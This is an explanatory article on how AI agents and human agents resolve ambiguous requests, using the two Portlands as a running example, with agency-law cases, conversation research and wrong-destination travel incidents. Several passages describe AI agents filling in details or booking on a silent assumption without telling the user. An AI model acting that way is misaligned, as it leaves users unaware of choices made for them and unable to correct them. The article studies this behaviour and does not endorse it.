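# Ask or Assume: How AI Agents Handle Ambiguous Requests in Delegated Tasks

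## The request, the agent and the possible responses

People have begun to ask AI systems to book seats, cancel hotel rooms and delete folders. A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user by taking actions, not only by giving answers. People phrase these requests much as they would to a colleague, and they leave some details unspecified. The agent has to settle those details before it acts, by asking the user or in some other way.

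Suppose a user in Chicago writes, "Book me the cheapest flight to Portland on Friday," to an agent that can pay with the user's card. Flights are on sale to both Portland, Oregon (PDX), and Portland, Maine (PWM), on the opposite coast. A friend would probably ask, "Which Portland?" The agent can ask too, or it can buy a ticket to one of the two cities without asking.

### How the sentence becomes a ticket

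The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that produces text. A model can't make a purchase by producing text alone, so developers connect it to tools. The model uses a tool call, a structured command with arguments such as an airport code, to act on another system. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with their arguments. The model returns a tool call. The application, not the model, runs the code and then sends back the result. The model then writes its answer or makes another call. Booking a flight would take several rounds: one to find the airport, one to search fares and one to pay.

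At some point in those rounds, the agent has to settle on one Portland. Ramp, a company that sells software for managing business spending, publishes the instructions for its flight-booking agent. In Ramp's *Book flight*, the departure and arrival fields each take a single airport code or city identifier. A city identifier can cover several airports, as New York's covers JFK, LaGuardia and Newark, but only because they all serve the same city. *AI Travel Tools*, from the flight-data vendor Ignav, explains that users type "Tokyo" but the fare search needs NRT or HND, so the agent should search for airports first. Landing at the less convenient Tokyo airport only means a longer train ride, whereas landing in the wrong Portland defeats the purpose of the trip.

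The model may make the choice itself, either by writing PDX into the field or by looking up "Portland", receiving two cities and taking the first. Or the lookup may return a single match although two exist, in which case the lookup's designer has made the choice and the model gets no indication that there was a choice to make. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiments around this possibility, using search tools that return the first match alone, the first match with a note that others may exist, one match and a count, or every match.

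An agent can fill in a missing detail without appearing to make a decision. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide, *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model enters "San Francisco, CA" in the location field. The user never typed the state, but nobody would object, since hardly anyone means another San Francisco. Adding a state to "Portland", however, would mean choosing between Oregon and Maine. The guide also covers a user who asks only "What's the weather?" The tool needs a location, and Anthropic warns that a model might supply one, such as New York, instead of asking.

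Checks on the form of the command don't catch the problem either. OpenAI offers a strict mode that ensures every call fits the tool's specification, with the right fields and types of value, but a call with PWM and a call with PDX would both meet that specification.

### Ambiguity, missing information and plain error

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible meanings that would lead to different actions. A Chicagoan who asks for a flight to Portland is unlikely to mean the Portlands in Texas, Tennessee or Dorset, so those meanings don't make the request ambiguous. A request with two plausible meanings isn't ambiguous in this sense if both lead to the same ticket.

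A request can also be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the agent needs to choose the right action. The Chicago user asked for the cheapest flight but gave no budget, so the agent can rank flights by price without knowing the most the user would pay. If the cheapest seat on Friday costs four times the usual fare, the user may prefer to stay at home. The user also did not mention a return flight. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing details from well-specified tasks to see how agents cope. It gives "Book a reasonable flight" as an example, with the budget missing.

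Some gaps in a request don't matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of natural language as a replacement for formal languages, distinguishes between details that the speaker cares about and expects the listener to infer, and details that the speaker is indifferent to. The Chicago user may not care whether the flight leaves from O'Hare or Midway, in which case either airport is right and asking would waste the user's time. But if the message omits the airport, the agent can't tell from the message alone whether the user is indifferent or prefers Midway because they live ten minutes away.

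Researchers define ambiguity and underspecification differently. Pu and colleagues use the terms much as they are used above. For them, an ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each leading to a potentially complete answer, while an underspecified one lacks information the agent needs to succeed. Two tests of agents, *AM-Bench* (2026) and *AgentAbstain* (2026), also treat missing and ambiguous information as separate conditions. But *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a paper on question answering, classes both as underspecified questions. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, treat ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request in its context. On their account, a calendar entry for a meeting in Maine would resolve the underspecification, but the word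 "Portland" would still be ambiguous. Anyone comparing figures from different studies needs to check which definitions each study uses.

In a plain error, the request is clear and the agent gets it wrong. She and her colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent picks the wrong tool and pays him $30. An agent can also pick the right tool but fill in an argument that nothing in the conversation supports. They keep a separate category for agents that commit to one of several plausible readings without checking, which includes buying the Oregon ticket without asking.

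If the Chicago user had written "Portland, Maine" and the agent had booked a flight to Portland, Oregon, the agent would have made a plain error. Asking first would only have made the user repeat what the message already said. The two failures look the same on a credit-card statement, but they have different remedies. Reading the request more carefully can prevent an error, but it cannot supply a fact the user never gave. Whether a failure counts as an error also depends on what the agent has already seen. If it had opened the calendar, found the meeting in Maine and booked Oregon anyway, it would have misread clear evidence.

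### What the agent can do about it

The agent's most direct option is to ask a clarifying question, which means asking the user which meaning they intend before acting. A user who is present can answer "Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine?" in a second. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks: the question interrupts the user, the work is delayed until the user replies, and users lose confidence in an agent that asks too much. When the agent is booking a flight, the delay can also cost money, because the fare may rise before the user reads the message. The benefit is that the user can correct the agent before it has done anything. The user may also learn from the question that there was a choice to make.

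Instead of asking, the agent can look for evidence in the user's calendar, past trips or the available flights. This takes none of the user's attention, but it takes some time and requires access to private records. A calendar entry that reads "dinner, Portland ME, Friday 7 pm" nearly settles the question, while three earlier trips to Oregon only shift the odds. Available flights are the weakest evidence and the easiest to misuse. If Friday's flights to Maine have sold out, the agent still doesn't know which Portland the user meant. The word "cheapest" could also lead it to price both cities and take the lower fare, as though the user had no preference between them. If the calendar is out of date, the user can catch the mistake only if the agent also asks, says what it concluded or shows the booking before paying.

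When an agent states an assumption, it picks one meaning, tells the user which, and continues without waiting for an answer, as in "Searching Chicago to Portland, Oregon, for Friday." The user only has to read one line. Under the heading "Infer silently, then say back", Ramp has the agent infer details such as the date and the type of trip without asking, then state them in a single line as it searches. The user can still correct everything during a search, because searching spends no money. If the agent's next step is to buy a ticket that the user cannot cancel, the user learns of the assumption too late to correct it.

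Confirmation comes later, once the agent has prepared the action. The agent shows it to the user and waits for approval. Ramp requires a preview that books nothing, then a message with the route, date, departure time and total, and then a clear yes. The user has to stop and read, and if the city is wrong the agent must search again, so the mistake takes longer to fix than it would have at the outset. But confirmation lets the user catch errors of every kind, including ones the agent is unaware of, whereas a clarifying question can only address a doubt the agent has noticed. The user can still miss an error if the display is unclear. "Portland, Friday, one adult" does not show which Portland the agent chose, and a traveller who does not know that PWM is in Maine may also approve a summary that gives only the airport code.

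Last, the agent can make a silent assumption by picking one meaning and acting on it without telling the user that there was a choice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how language models treat ambiguous questions, calls these "hidden assumptions about the user's intent". A silent assumption causes the user no trouble at first, and none later if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the user has to discover the mistake without help, perhaps from the receipt or at the airport. An outside observer also can't tell whether the model identified both Portlands without mentioning the ambiguity or identified only one. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, therefore examine separately whether agents that write long research reports recognise that a query is incomplete and what they then do.

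Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for which of these responses entitle an agent to act. Before the user loses the chance to object, each claim on which the action rests must meet one of three conditions: the agent has verified it, the user has settled it or authorised the action as it stands, or the agent has disclosed it while the action can still be undone. For the Chicago ticket, the claim is that the user means the city printed on it. Good evidence, a clarifying question and an adequate confirmation can all meet the standard. A stated assumption meets it only if the user can still cancel the ticket, and a silent assumption does not meet it, however likely the guess is to be right. The standard is strict and doesn't account for the burden of answering a question, so an agent that followed it exactly would treat a doubt about a $10 bus fare like a doubt about a flight across the country.

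An agent can ask too little or too much because it isn't told how much of a burden each question is. Under-asking means failing to ask when the answer would improve the result. Over-asking means asking when the answer wouldn't help enough to justify the interruption. To avoid both, an agent has to weigh the burden of a question against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning a fact before acting.

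### Repeated runs and simulated users

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that, when choosing an airport code, a model gives PDX (Portland, Oregon) a probability of 0.8 and PWM (Portland, Maine) 0.2. The same request from the same user would then produce a ticket to Maine about one time in five, even without the other causes that make guesses vary.

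A single run, meaning one complete attempt at a task, therefore reveals little about an agent. Run-to-run consistency is how often an agent does the same thing when given the same request in the same circumstances. Zhao and colleagues, for example, gave each agent sixteen tasks and ran every task five times under each condition. A consistent agent can still be wrong, as when it books Oregon on every run, even for travellers who are going to Maine.

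That many runs would be too much for human volunteers, so many experiments use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and answers the agent's questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses one to compare strategies for asking and assuming. In the version that Pu and colleagues built, the agent asks questions by making a tool call. The simulated user has the full original task and the details that the experimenters removed. It answers questions about those details and tells the agent to use its best judgement on anything else. A real user may be asleep when the agent asks, or may reply without resolving the ambiguity, for example by saying only "Portland".

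## When human agents ask before acting

Judges have argued for a century and a half about when an agent with unclear instructions should have asked before acting. In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A broker who buys sugar for a merchant is an agent. So is a bank that pays a customer's cheque, because the cheque is the customer's order to the bank to pay someone out of the customer's money, as Lord Atkinson explained in the House of Lords' *Westminster Bank Ltd v Hilton* (1926). Judges made these rules for people and companies, and who pays for an AI agent's mistake is a separate question.

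In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) set out the English rule on unclear instructions for the UK Supreme Court. If a customer's instruction leaves it unclear what the bank has to do, the bank must take reasonable care in working it out. An agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of an instruction does not break the contract, even if the principal meant something else, as long as it was also reasonable to rely on that reading. An agent could therefore read an order sensibly and still be at fault for acting on it when a phone call would have settled what it meant.

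### A guess in good faith

One of the cases behind the rule is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm of commission agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that fifty tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable vessel. The firm could find only about 400 tons at his price, so it bought and shipped that. Livingston refused to take it, because he read his order as asking for one full cargo in one ship. The firm had understood that it could send the sugar in parts. The Lords held that the letter could be read either way, and that a principal who writes an ambiguous order can't disown the agent's choice on the ground that he meant the other.

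Letters between Mauritius and Liverpool took weeks each way. If the firm had written back to ask, the price of sugar could have moved out of Livingston's range before his answer arrived.

American courts adopted much the same rule. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) quoted the first Restatement of Agency, a summary of American case law, under which an agent is not liable for following "a reasonable but erroneous interpretation" of ambiguous orders. A North Carolina judgment in the case.law collection concerned an ambiguous telegram containing the words "plug for us". The court relied on a rule from the treatise *Story on Agency*: if the language is open to different readings and the agent follows one while the principal intended another, "the principal will be bound, and the agent will be exonerated".

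This rule settles who pays for a mistake, but a principal also cares about getting what they wanted. Livingston still had 400 tons of sugar that he didn't want. If a customer with a meeting in Portland, Maine, asks for a flight to "Portland" and the travel agent reasonably books one to Oregon, the agent may owe the customer nothing, but the customer will still miss the meeting.

### When the doubt is plain

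By 1983 an agent could usually reach the principal the same day. That year an English court decided *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank*, a dispute between two banks over a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Leggatt quotes Lord Justice Robert Goff, who accepted that an agent will normally expect to act on instructions without further inquiry. But if the ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", Goff thought it "may well be right" for the agent to have the principal clear it up first, "if time permits". He added that modern communications made this easier. His wording leaves room for an agent who sees the ambiguity but has no time to resolve it.

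An Arizona court had gone further in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Judge Krucker, 1970). William Gardenhire and his former wife had jointly sold a half-interest in some land. The buyers owed $18,000. They paid $5,000 at once and were to pay the rest in monthly instalments of at least $200. Gardenhire told the company handling the payments to send his share of each instalment to his former wife, as support for their three children. He kept the right to stop this on sixty days' notice. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31, and the company passed the money on to her without consulting him. A year later he learned that the children were in foster care and tried to cancel the arrangement, but no payments remained.

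The trial court found for the company, and the appeal court reversed. Krucker reasoned that child support is normally paid monthly and that Gardenhire's letter tied the money to child support. The letter also allowed that he might never receive anything, and the sale contract let the buyers pay early. Once they did pay early, those terms left his intention in doubt, and the company had a duty to call him.

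Gardenhire's letter worked well for a year, then became ambiguous when something happened that its wording did not cover. Similarly, a traveller's request to "book the usual hotel" becomes ambiguous if the hotel closes for repairs. An agent that checks a request for ambiguity only at the start would miss such cases.

Krucker took the duty to ask from the second Restatement of Agency. Under section 44, an agent can safely act on a good-faith reading of an instruction only if the agent has no notice of the facts that make it ambiguous. An agent who should realise that conflicting interpretations are possible ordinarily has no authority to act and must get more definite instructions. This is stricter than Goff's remark. It leaves an agent who notices the ambiguity little room to act on the likelier meaning, although the word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions.

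The current version puts more weight on what the agent knows. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 2.01 of its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives an agent authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Section 2.02, reprinted in part by Open Casebook, an online library of law-teaching texts, defines a reasonable interpretation. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal's words in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of.

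Suppose a travel agent knows that a client who grew up in Maine always says "Portland" for the city there. Most other callers may mean Oregon, but the agent has to book Maine for this client. If a different client has emailed the agent an invitation to a dinner in Maine, that invitation is part of the context even if the agent forgets to look at it. Without such evidence, an agent who sees two equally good readings would struggle to show that they reasonably believed the client wanted Oregon. Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their authority, so the agent would be wise to ask.

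### The telegram with the wrong number

Even experienced judges can disagree about whether an instruction was plainly in doubt. In *Westminster Bank v Hilton*, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. When the cheque arrived, the bank paid it. Leggatt recounts that three judges in the Court of Appeal found the bank in breach of its duty of care, because the circumstances should have made it suspect a mistake in the number and check with the customer. The House of Lords did not question the duty but found that the bank had not breached it.

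The disagreement was about how much weight to give the cheque number. Unlike the payee and the amount, the number belongs to only one cheque, though a wrong digit looks like the obvious slip when the other two details are correct. A customer who stops a cheque may well write another to the same person for the same sum, and the bank had taken the cheque in front of it for such a replacement. The Lords thought this a reasonable mistake.

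So an agent can explain away a doubt before fully noticing it. The bank saw a number that didn't match, found an innocent reason for the mismatch, and paid without comparing two readings. The same thing can happen when a traveller asks for "Portland, the airport near Freeport" and the agent has already decided on Oregon. The agent may dismiss the unfamiliar detail as irrelevant, although Freeport is in Maine.

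### When asking is the mistake

An agent can also be at fault for holding back. The claimant in Leggatt's case, Fiona Philipp, lost £700,000 after criminals posing as investigators persuaded her and her husband to move their savings to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that Barclays should have refused her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a bank has a strict duty to carry out a customer's clear instruction promptly, regardless of whether the payment is wise.

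Leggatt mentions a New Zealand case that shows how strict the duty is. A bank refused to make a payment because it believed the payment would help someone commit a breach of trust. The Supreme Court of New Zealand held that even a reasonable belief was no defence. To justify refusing a clear instruction, the bank had to show that the payment would actually have made it liable.

Banks do have to make inquiries in one kind of case where the instruction looks clear. If a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company director or a partner in a firm is using cheque-signing authority to steal from the business, it must check before paying. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale*, a solicitor had drawn on his firm's client account to gamble. Lord Justice Parker asked whether a reasonable banker would have seen a "serious or real possibility" of fraud, which need not amount to a probability. Lord Justice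 May considered how many cheques banks handle each day and expected them to hold one up for inquiries only rarely.

Those judgments concern dishonesty rather than ambiguous wording, but they address the same practical difficulty. Parker's test allows for asking even when the innocent explanation is more likely. On that approach, a travel agent who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the caller means Maine rather than Oregon has a good reason to ask. May's point explains why the agent shouldn't ask about every remote possibility. Asking every caller who says Portland whether they mean the one in Texas would waste a great deal of time.

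Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before making each of her two transfers, one of £400,000 and one of £300,000. Both times she confirmed that she had requested the transfer and wanted to go ahead. The bank learned from the calls that it had understood her correctly, but not that she was mistaken about whom she was paying. Confirmation has the same limit when someone books travel. The traveller will notice if the agent picked the wrong Portland, but a traveller who has misremembered where the meeting is will confirm the wrong city.

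In some trades, the person giving an order must make it unambiguous before sending it. *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* discusses a case in which instructions weren't "complete and precise", as the 1993 international rules for letters of credit required. A search form that won't run until the traveller has chosen an airport works similarly.

### Questions in ordinary conversation

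People often ask questions like "Which one?" in everyday conversation. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) compared recordings of informal conversation in twelve languages and found that, on average, someone interrupted to sort out a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. Linguists call this repair. The figure includes mishearing as well as misunderstanding, so it doesn't measure how often people query an ambiguous request, but it does show that interruptions for repair are a normal part of conversation.

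Dingemanse and his colleagues found the same basic kinds of question in all twelve languages. A listener who has missed everything says "Huh?" One who has missed a detail asks for it, as in "Portland where?" And one who has a good idea of the answer offers it for confirmation, as in "Portland, Maine?" People tended to use the most specific question they could. A specific question takes a little more work to ask than "Huh?", but the other person has much less to do in reply.

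Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, had already explained this kind of preference. In their experiment, one student described twelve abstract figures so that a partner, who couldn't see the first student's set, could put a matching set in the same order. Each pair did the task six times. The describers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the last, because the pairs had agreed on short names. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that people try to minimise their combined effort. A speaker may therefore offer a rough description and let the listener query it, if that takes less work overall than composing a perfect one.

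On this account, leaving out the state when asking for a flight to Portland isn't careless. Among friends in Maine, "Portland" is enough, and anyone who is unsure can ask. But the shorter request works only if unsure listeners do ask. If they guess instead, the speaker may end up with a ticket to Portland, Oregon.

### Taking a booking by telephone

People also check more carefully when more depends on the answer. Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication* that people look for enough evidence of understanding to serve their current purpose, and that the medium affects how much work this takes. When the exact wording matters, as with a telephone number, listeners often repeat it back piece by piece.

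An agent booking a flight by telephone should also ask before acting. A question takes only a few seconds while the caller is on the line, but a mistake may go unnoticed until the traveller reaches the airport. The agent should first confirm the city and its state or country, then the airport if the city has more than one, because the caller can't choose between airports until both people have the same city in mind. Confirming the country also helps distinguish names that sound alike, such as Granada in Spain and Grenada in the Caribbean.

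The agent should then read the whole itinerary back: "Chicago O'Hare to Portland, Maine, this Friday, one adult." This confirmation gives the caller a second chance to catch an error, now with all the details together. The agent should use place names, since the caller may not know the airport codes.

### Builders who didn't ask

People working together don't always take this much care. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Chris Madge, Matthew Purver and Massimo Poesio (2025) examined conversations between people playing a building game in a version of *Minecraft*, a video game in which players make structures out of blocks. The architect could see the target structure but couldn't touch any blocks, and typed instructions to the builder, who couldn't see the target. The researchers combined two sets of expert annotations for about 100 of these conversations, one marking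 phrases that could refer to more than one thing and the other marking the players' questions.

The builders had sixteen chances to ask about an ambiguous reference to something in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends. Each time, they picked a meaning and placed a block without asking first. Sometimes they guessed wrong. When one architect told the builder to place a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong block and the architect replied, "not the one you just placed." The builder fixed it and asked, "like that?"

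People did ask for clarification. The same conversations contained 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. About three-quarters of the conversations included a clarification question, and a similar share included a confirmation question. Builders asked what colour the blocks should be, which way to orient them, and whether to place a block diagonally ("diagonally or nah?"). They also interrupted to save the architect some typing. For example, when they spotted a pattern, they asked whether to repeat it on the other side. They often acted first, then asked questions like "is this right?"

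Most of these questions were about information the architect had left out. The builders asked about this kind of underspecification far more readily than about ambiguity. A builder who doesn't know the colour has no obvious guess, since six are available. When an instruction could refer to either of two red ends, one may look more likely, and the builder may not even notice the other.

The annotators also marked 24 places where a phrase could refer to more than one part of the conversation. Many ambiguities in the conversations were harmless. If an architect types "that's perfect", the builder does the same thing next whether "that" is the last block or the whole tower. The references to objects in the game are better evidence that people guess when it matters, but there are only sixteen of them.

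Madge and colleagues then gave language models the conversations up to the same points. On the sixteen ambiguous references to objects, Llama 3.3, the largest model they tested, asked five questions that addressed the ambiguity. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 asked three, Llama 3.2 asked two and the older Llama 2 asked none. For "the red end", Llama 3.3 asked which end the architect meant and gave the coordinates of both.

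This doesn't mean the models were better at noticing ambiguity. The researchers told them they "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, and their reply form had a space for one. The human builders had no such instruction. Llama 3.3 asked 383 questions across all the test points, more than any other model, but still missed most of the sixteen ambiguities. Only one person judged whether each question was relevant, and nobody measured whether asking would have improved the building. The models are also small or old by 2026 standards, so the counts are a poor guide to what current agents do.

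Madge and colleagues suspected that asking depends on reasoning, so they tested Llama 2 with a prompt to think step by step. Its relevant questions rose from none to one, and to three when they also gave it a worked example. In that example, a builder told to put a red block on "the blue block" notices that there are three blue blocks and asks which one to use, so Llama 2 may have been copying the example rather than reasoning. With so few cases, even the difference between none and three could be due to chance.

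Madge and colleagues observed human builders, but not the models, acting and then asking "like that?" This habit probably explains much of the humans' success without asking first, because it lets a builder guess and still find out quickly whether the guess was right.

### A block and a plane ticket

In the building game, guessing was often more efficient than asking. Suppose that asking which red end the architect means takes five seconds, including the reply, and that moving a misplaced block also takes five. A builder with no idea which end is right will guess correctly half the time, so guessing loses two and a half seconds on average, compared with five for asking.

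Asking before booking a plane ticket still takes a few seconds, but a wrong guess could cost several hundred dollars. Even a traveller who can get a refund has to notice the mistake first, and by then the cheap seat to the right city may be gone.

The architect was also watching, so when the builder placed a block on one red end, the architect could see how the builder had understood the instruction without the builder having to type the assumption. When an AI agent writes PDX into an airport field, the user sees nothing unless the agent describes its choice.

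A flight search spends no money, so it is much more like the block. An agent could reasonably guess the city for the search, as long as it names the city and state above the results, and then ask before buying. The search and the purchase start from the same request, so whether to ask depends on the action.

Actions that are easy to undo one at a time can take a lot of work to undo together. In one of the building games, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side" and the builder went ahead without checking what that meant. The builder later had to make what Madge and colleagues call an "extensive revision". Each block was easy to move, but there were a lot of them. Similarly, a travel agent who guesses Oregon and books a flight, a hotel and a rental car has made three purchases that depend on one guess. A single question before the first booking would have settled the destination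 for all three.

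## How booking services make travellers identify the place

Most flight-booking websites make travellers identify their destination before showing any fares. When a traveller types "Portland", a list opens under the box with entries such as "Portland, OR (PDX)" and "Portland, ME (PWM)", and the search won't start until the traveller picks one. The choice is technically necessary because a fare search needs an airport or city code. It also means that every customer specifies which place they mean, which a human agent might forget to ask.

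A traveller who has never heard of the Portland in Maine will see it on the list beside the one in Oregon. The list is less useful to people in a hurry, who may pick the top entry without reading the state. It can't help someone who wrongly remembers that the meeting is in Oregon.

Travellers can also notice a mistake in the search results. A nonstop flight from Chicago takes more than four hours to Oregon and less than three to Maine, so the flight time may look wrong to someone who knows roughly how long the trip should be. Price is a weaker clue, because travellers tend to welcome a low fare without wondering why it is low.

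A review page then shows the whole trip before payment, so the traveller can catch a wrong date, a misspelt passenger name or, if the page gives the state or country, the wrong city. The payment step catches almost none of these mistakes, because a bank will approve a fare to either Portland. The itinerary emailed afterwards contains much the same details as the review page, but the traveller can read it at leisure and forward it to someone who knows better, such as the colleague waiting in Maine. By then the traveller has paid, and a mistake is cheap to fix only if they can still cancel.

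Some systems book a flight without a separate step to confirm the airport. In a sample conversation that Google Cloud publishes for an automated airline helpdesk, a customer gives "New York" as the departure city, and the cheapest offer leaves from JFK. When the customer accepts, the software books the flight at once and promises an email with the details. A customer who lives next to LaGuardia can object only when the offer appears, and would have to notice the code "JFK" among the times and prices.

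### What an airport code settles

A three-letter airport code identifies one airport. Once a booking contains PDX or PWM, nobody handling it later has to interpret "Portland" again, but the code doesn't show whether the traveller wanted that airport.

Other codes stand for a whole city. LON covers Heathrow, Gatwick and London's other airports, and NYC covers the three around New York. Searching by city code finds more flights, but the traveller may land across the city from where they are staying, or have to cross it to catch a connection.

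City codes group airports that serve the same place, but some websites group airports whose cities share a name. RatePunk's *Cheap flights from Canada to Sydney* describes the airport at Sydney, Nova Scotia, a small town on Canada's east coast. It then advises readers to search for "Sydney (Any)", because one Sydney airport is sometimes cheaper than the others, and names Kingsford Smith, in Australia, as the cheapest. Choosing by price makes sense for airports that serve the same city, such as Heathrow and Gatwick, but these Sydney airports are in different countries.

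Codes are also hard to read. The one for Sydney, Nova Scotia, is YQY, which few people would connect with the name. Granada in Spain is GRX and Grenada in the Caribbean is GND. The codes for San José in Costa Rica (SJO) and San Juan in Puerto Rico (SJU) differ by one letter. The travel blog From Home and Back describes a woman who flew to San José thinking she was going to San Juan. She had once booked a client to Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon.

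A code therefore needs a full place name next to it. On a page of fares from the comparison site Momondo, the individual flight listings show only "YQY" and "Sydney". The heading above them mentions Nova Scotia, but a traveller comparing prices further down the page may no longer be looking at it.

### Grenada instead of Granada

In 2013 Edward Gamson and his partner, Lowell Canaday, set out to visit the Alhambra in Granada, Spain. They flew from Washington to London, but their connecting flight took them to Grenada, in the Caribbean. According to *Buy a vowel?*, an Associated Press report (Gresko, 2014), Gamson had explained his plans to the British Airways agent who made the reservation. In The Independent's *The flight where check-in turned into cock-up*, he insists that he made it "absolutely clear" that he meant the city in Spain.

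So the agent chose the airport, and the couple could check the choice only by reading their ticket. They said in their lawsuit that the electronic ticket read "Grenada", with no country, airport code or flight duration. The only sign of the mistake was a single letter, which people expecting to read "Granada" can easily miss. "West Indies" would have been much harder to overlook.

The couple found out in the air, when the seat-back map showed the plane heading west. Gamson asked a crew member, who replied, "Spain? What are you talking about". A post on the blog View from the Wing expressed surprise that they had missed an earlier clue, since the connection would have meant changing from Heathrow to Gatwick. One reader pointed out that a flight to Granada would also have required a change of airport, so the transfer wouldn't have seemed odd.

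The rest of the trip should have made the agent suspicious. Gamson was attending a dental conference in Lisbon and planned to fly home from there, so a detour to the Caribbean between London and Lisbon made little sense. Checking the whole itinerary might have revealed the error, which nobody noticed from the destination alone.

British Airways had reason to know about the problem. A week before Gamson's flight, Lamenda Kingdon, a 62-year-old from Plymouth in England, had also set out for Granada and landed in Grenada. Avios, a company with the same owner as British Airways, had booked her tickets. It reimbursed her and, Courthouse News reports, sent her on to Spain. Two such mistakes in so short a time suggest that something in the booking process made the error easy, though neither case shows exactly what the booking staff heard or typed.

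Gamson and Canaday never reached Granada. British Airways said they had declined new flights there and that it had given them other free flights and frequent-flyer points. They sued the airline for $34,000 in a local court in Washington. British Airways moved the case to federal court, where it argued that the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international travel, blocked the claim. In *Gamson v. British Airways, PLC* (2014), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sent the case back to the local court. He reasoned that the couple were complaining about the booking, whereas the treaty deals with carrying passengers.

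That ruling decided which court would hear the case, not whether the airline was at fault. The final outcome is less certain. In *Couple Sued British Airways After Trip To Caribbean Instead Of Spain*, an article on a jobs website, Fort (2024) writes that a judge dismissed the claim because the airline had taken the couple to the destination on their ticket, but he names no court or date. He also writes that the couple took seven flights to get where they wanted to go, while Gresko reports that they never saw Granada. If Fort is right about the dismissal, the couple lost because they had overlooked one letter in the destination's name.

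### The cheaper Sydney

The Irish Times' *Teenager accidentally flies to the wrong Sydney* reports that Milan Schipper, an 18-year-old from the Netherlands, chose his own flight. He wanted to backpack around Australia and searched online for flights from Amsterdam to Sydney. One took 22 hours and cost almost €200 less than all the others, so he booked it. During a stopover in Toronto, he saw how small the next plane was and wondered whether it could reach Australia. The map on his seat screen then showed that he was flying to Sydney, Nova Scotia. Going on to Australia from there would have cost another €1,500 and taken more than 30 hours, so he flew home.

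The article doesn't describe how the website labelled the destination. Schipper said he realised there was another Sydney only when he saw the map, so if he picked his destination from a list, either the list didn't include both cities or he didn't read it closely. The 22-hour duration would have reassured him, because a trip from Amsterdam to Australia takes about that long. If a website mixes flights to both Sydneys and sorts them by price, it may list a flight to the wrong Sydney first.

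An American woman on the same flight had made the same mistake. In 2002, a British couple who had bought their tickets over the internet also landed in Nova Scotia, according to *Sydney, Canada?* (Los Angeles Times). Travel agencies have sent people there too. *Dutch travellers land in wrong Sydney* (Global News) describes a grandfather and his 15-year-old grandson who had booked through a Dutch agency to visit family in Australia, and *Italian tourists end up in the wrong Sydney* (Maclean's) describes a couple whose agency made the error. *A tale of two Sydneys* (South China Morning Post) reports at least one lost traveller a year. The error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many people book flights to Australia, but it must be tiny.

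Schipper and Gamson both discovered their mistakes from a map. Two travellers in the South China Morning Post article discovered theirs from an announcement. They had boarded a plane in Vancouver for a holiday in Costa Rica when the flight attendant welcomed them to a three-hour trip to San Jose. Three hours seemed too short, and the plane was in fact going to California. They had presumably seen the name "San Jose" several times by then, but it looked right because both cities share it. A traveller can catch this kind of mistake only from something that differs between the two places, such as the country, or the duration or direction of the flight.

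### Confirming a place by voice

A caller can't see a list, so the designers of telephone booking systems had to make the system check the place in conversation. Their approach goes back to GUS, a travel-planning program that Daniel Bobrow and his colleagues described in 1977. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, explain that GUS introduced the frame, which is essentially a form with blanks, called slots, for details such as the destination and the date. Each slot has a question attached, such as "Where are you going?" The simplest frame-based systems ask questions until every slot is full, then search a database and report the result. Companies began to use the design widely only around 2010.

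A system that works this way will ask for a missing date because it can detect an empty slot, but it can miss an ambiguous answer. If a caller answers "Portland", the system fills the destination slot and moves on to the next question. Later it has to turn the name into an airport code. Jurafsky and Martin describe dictionaries for this step, which record, for example, that "SF" and "San Francisco" both mean SFO. If the dictionary has only one entry for "Portland", every caller who gives that answer gets the same airport, whether they meant Oregon or Maine. Like the builders in the *Minecraft* study, such a system detects missing details more readily than ambiguous ones.

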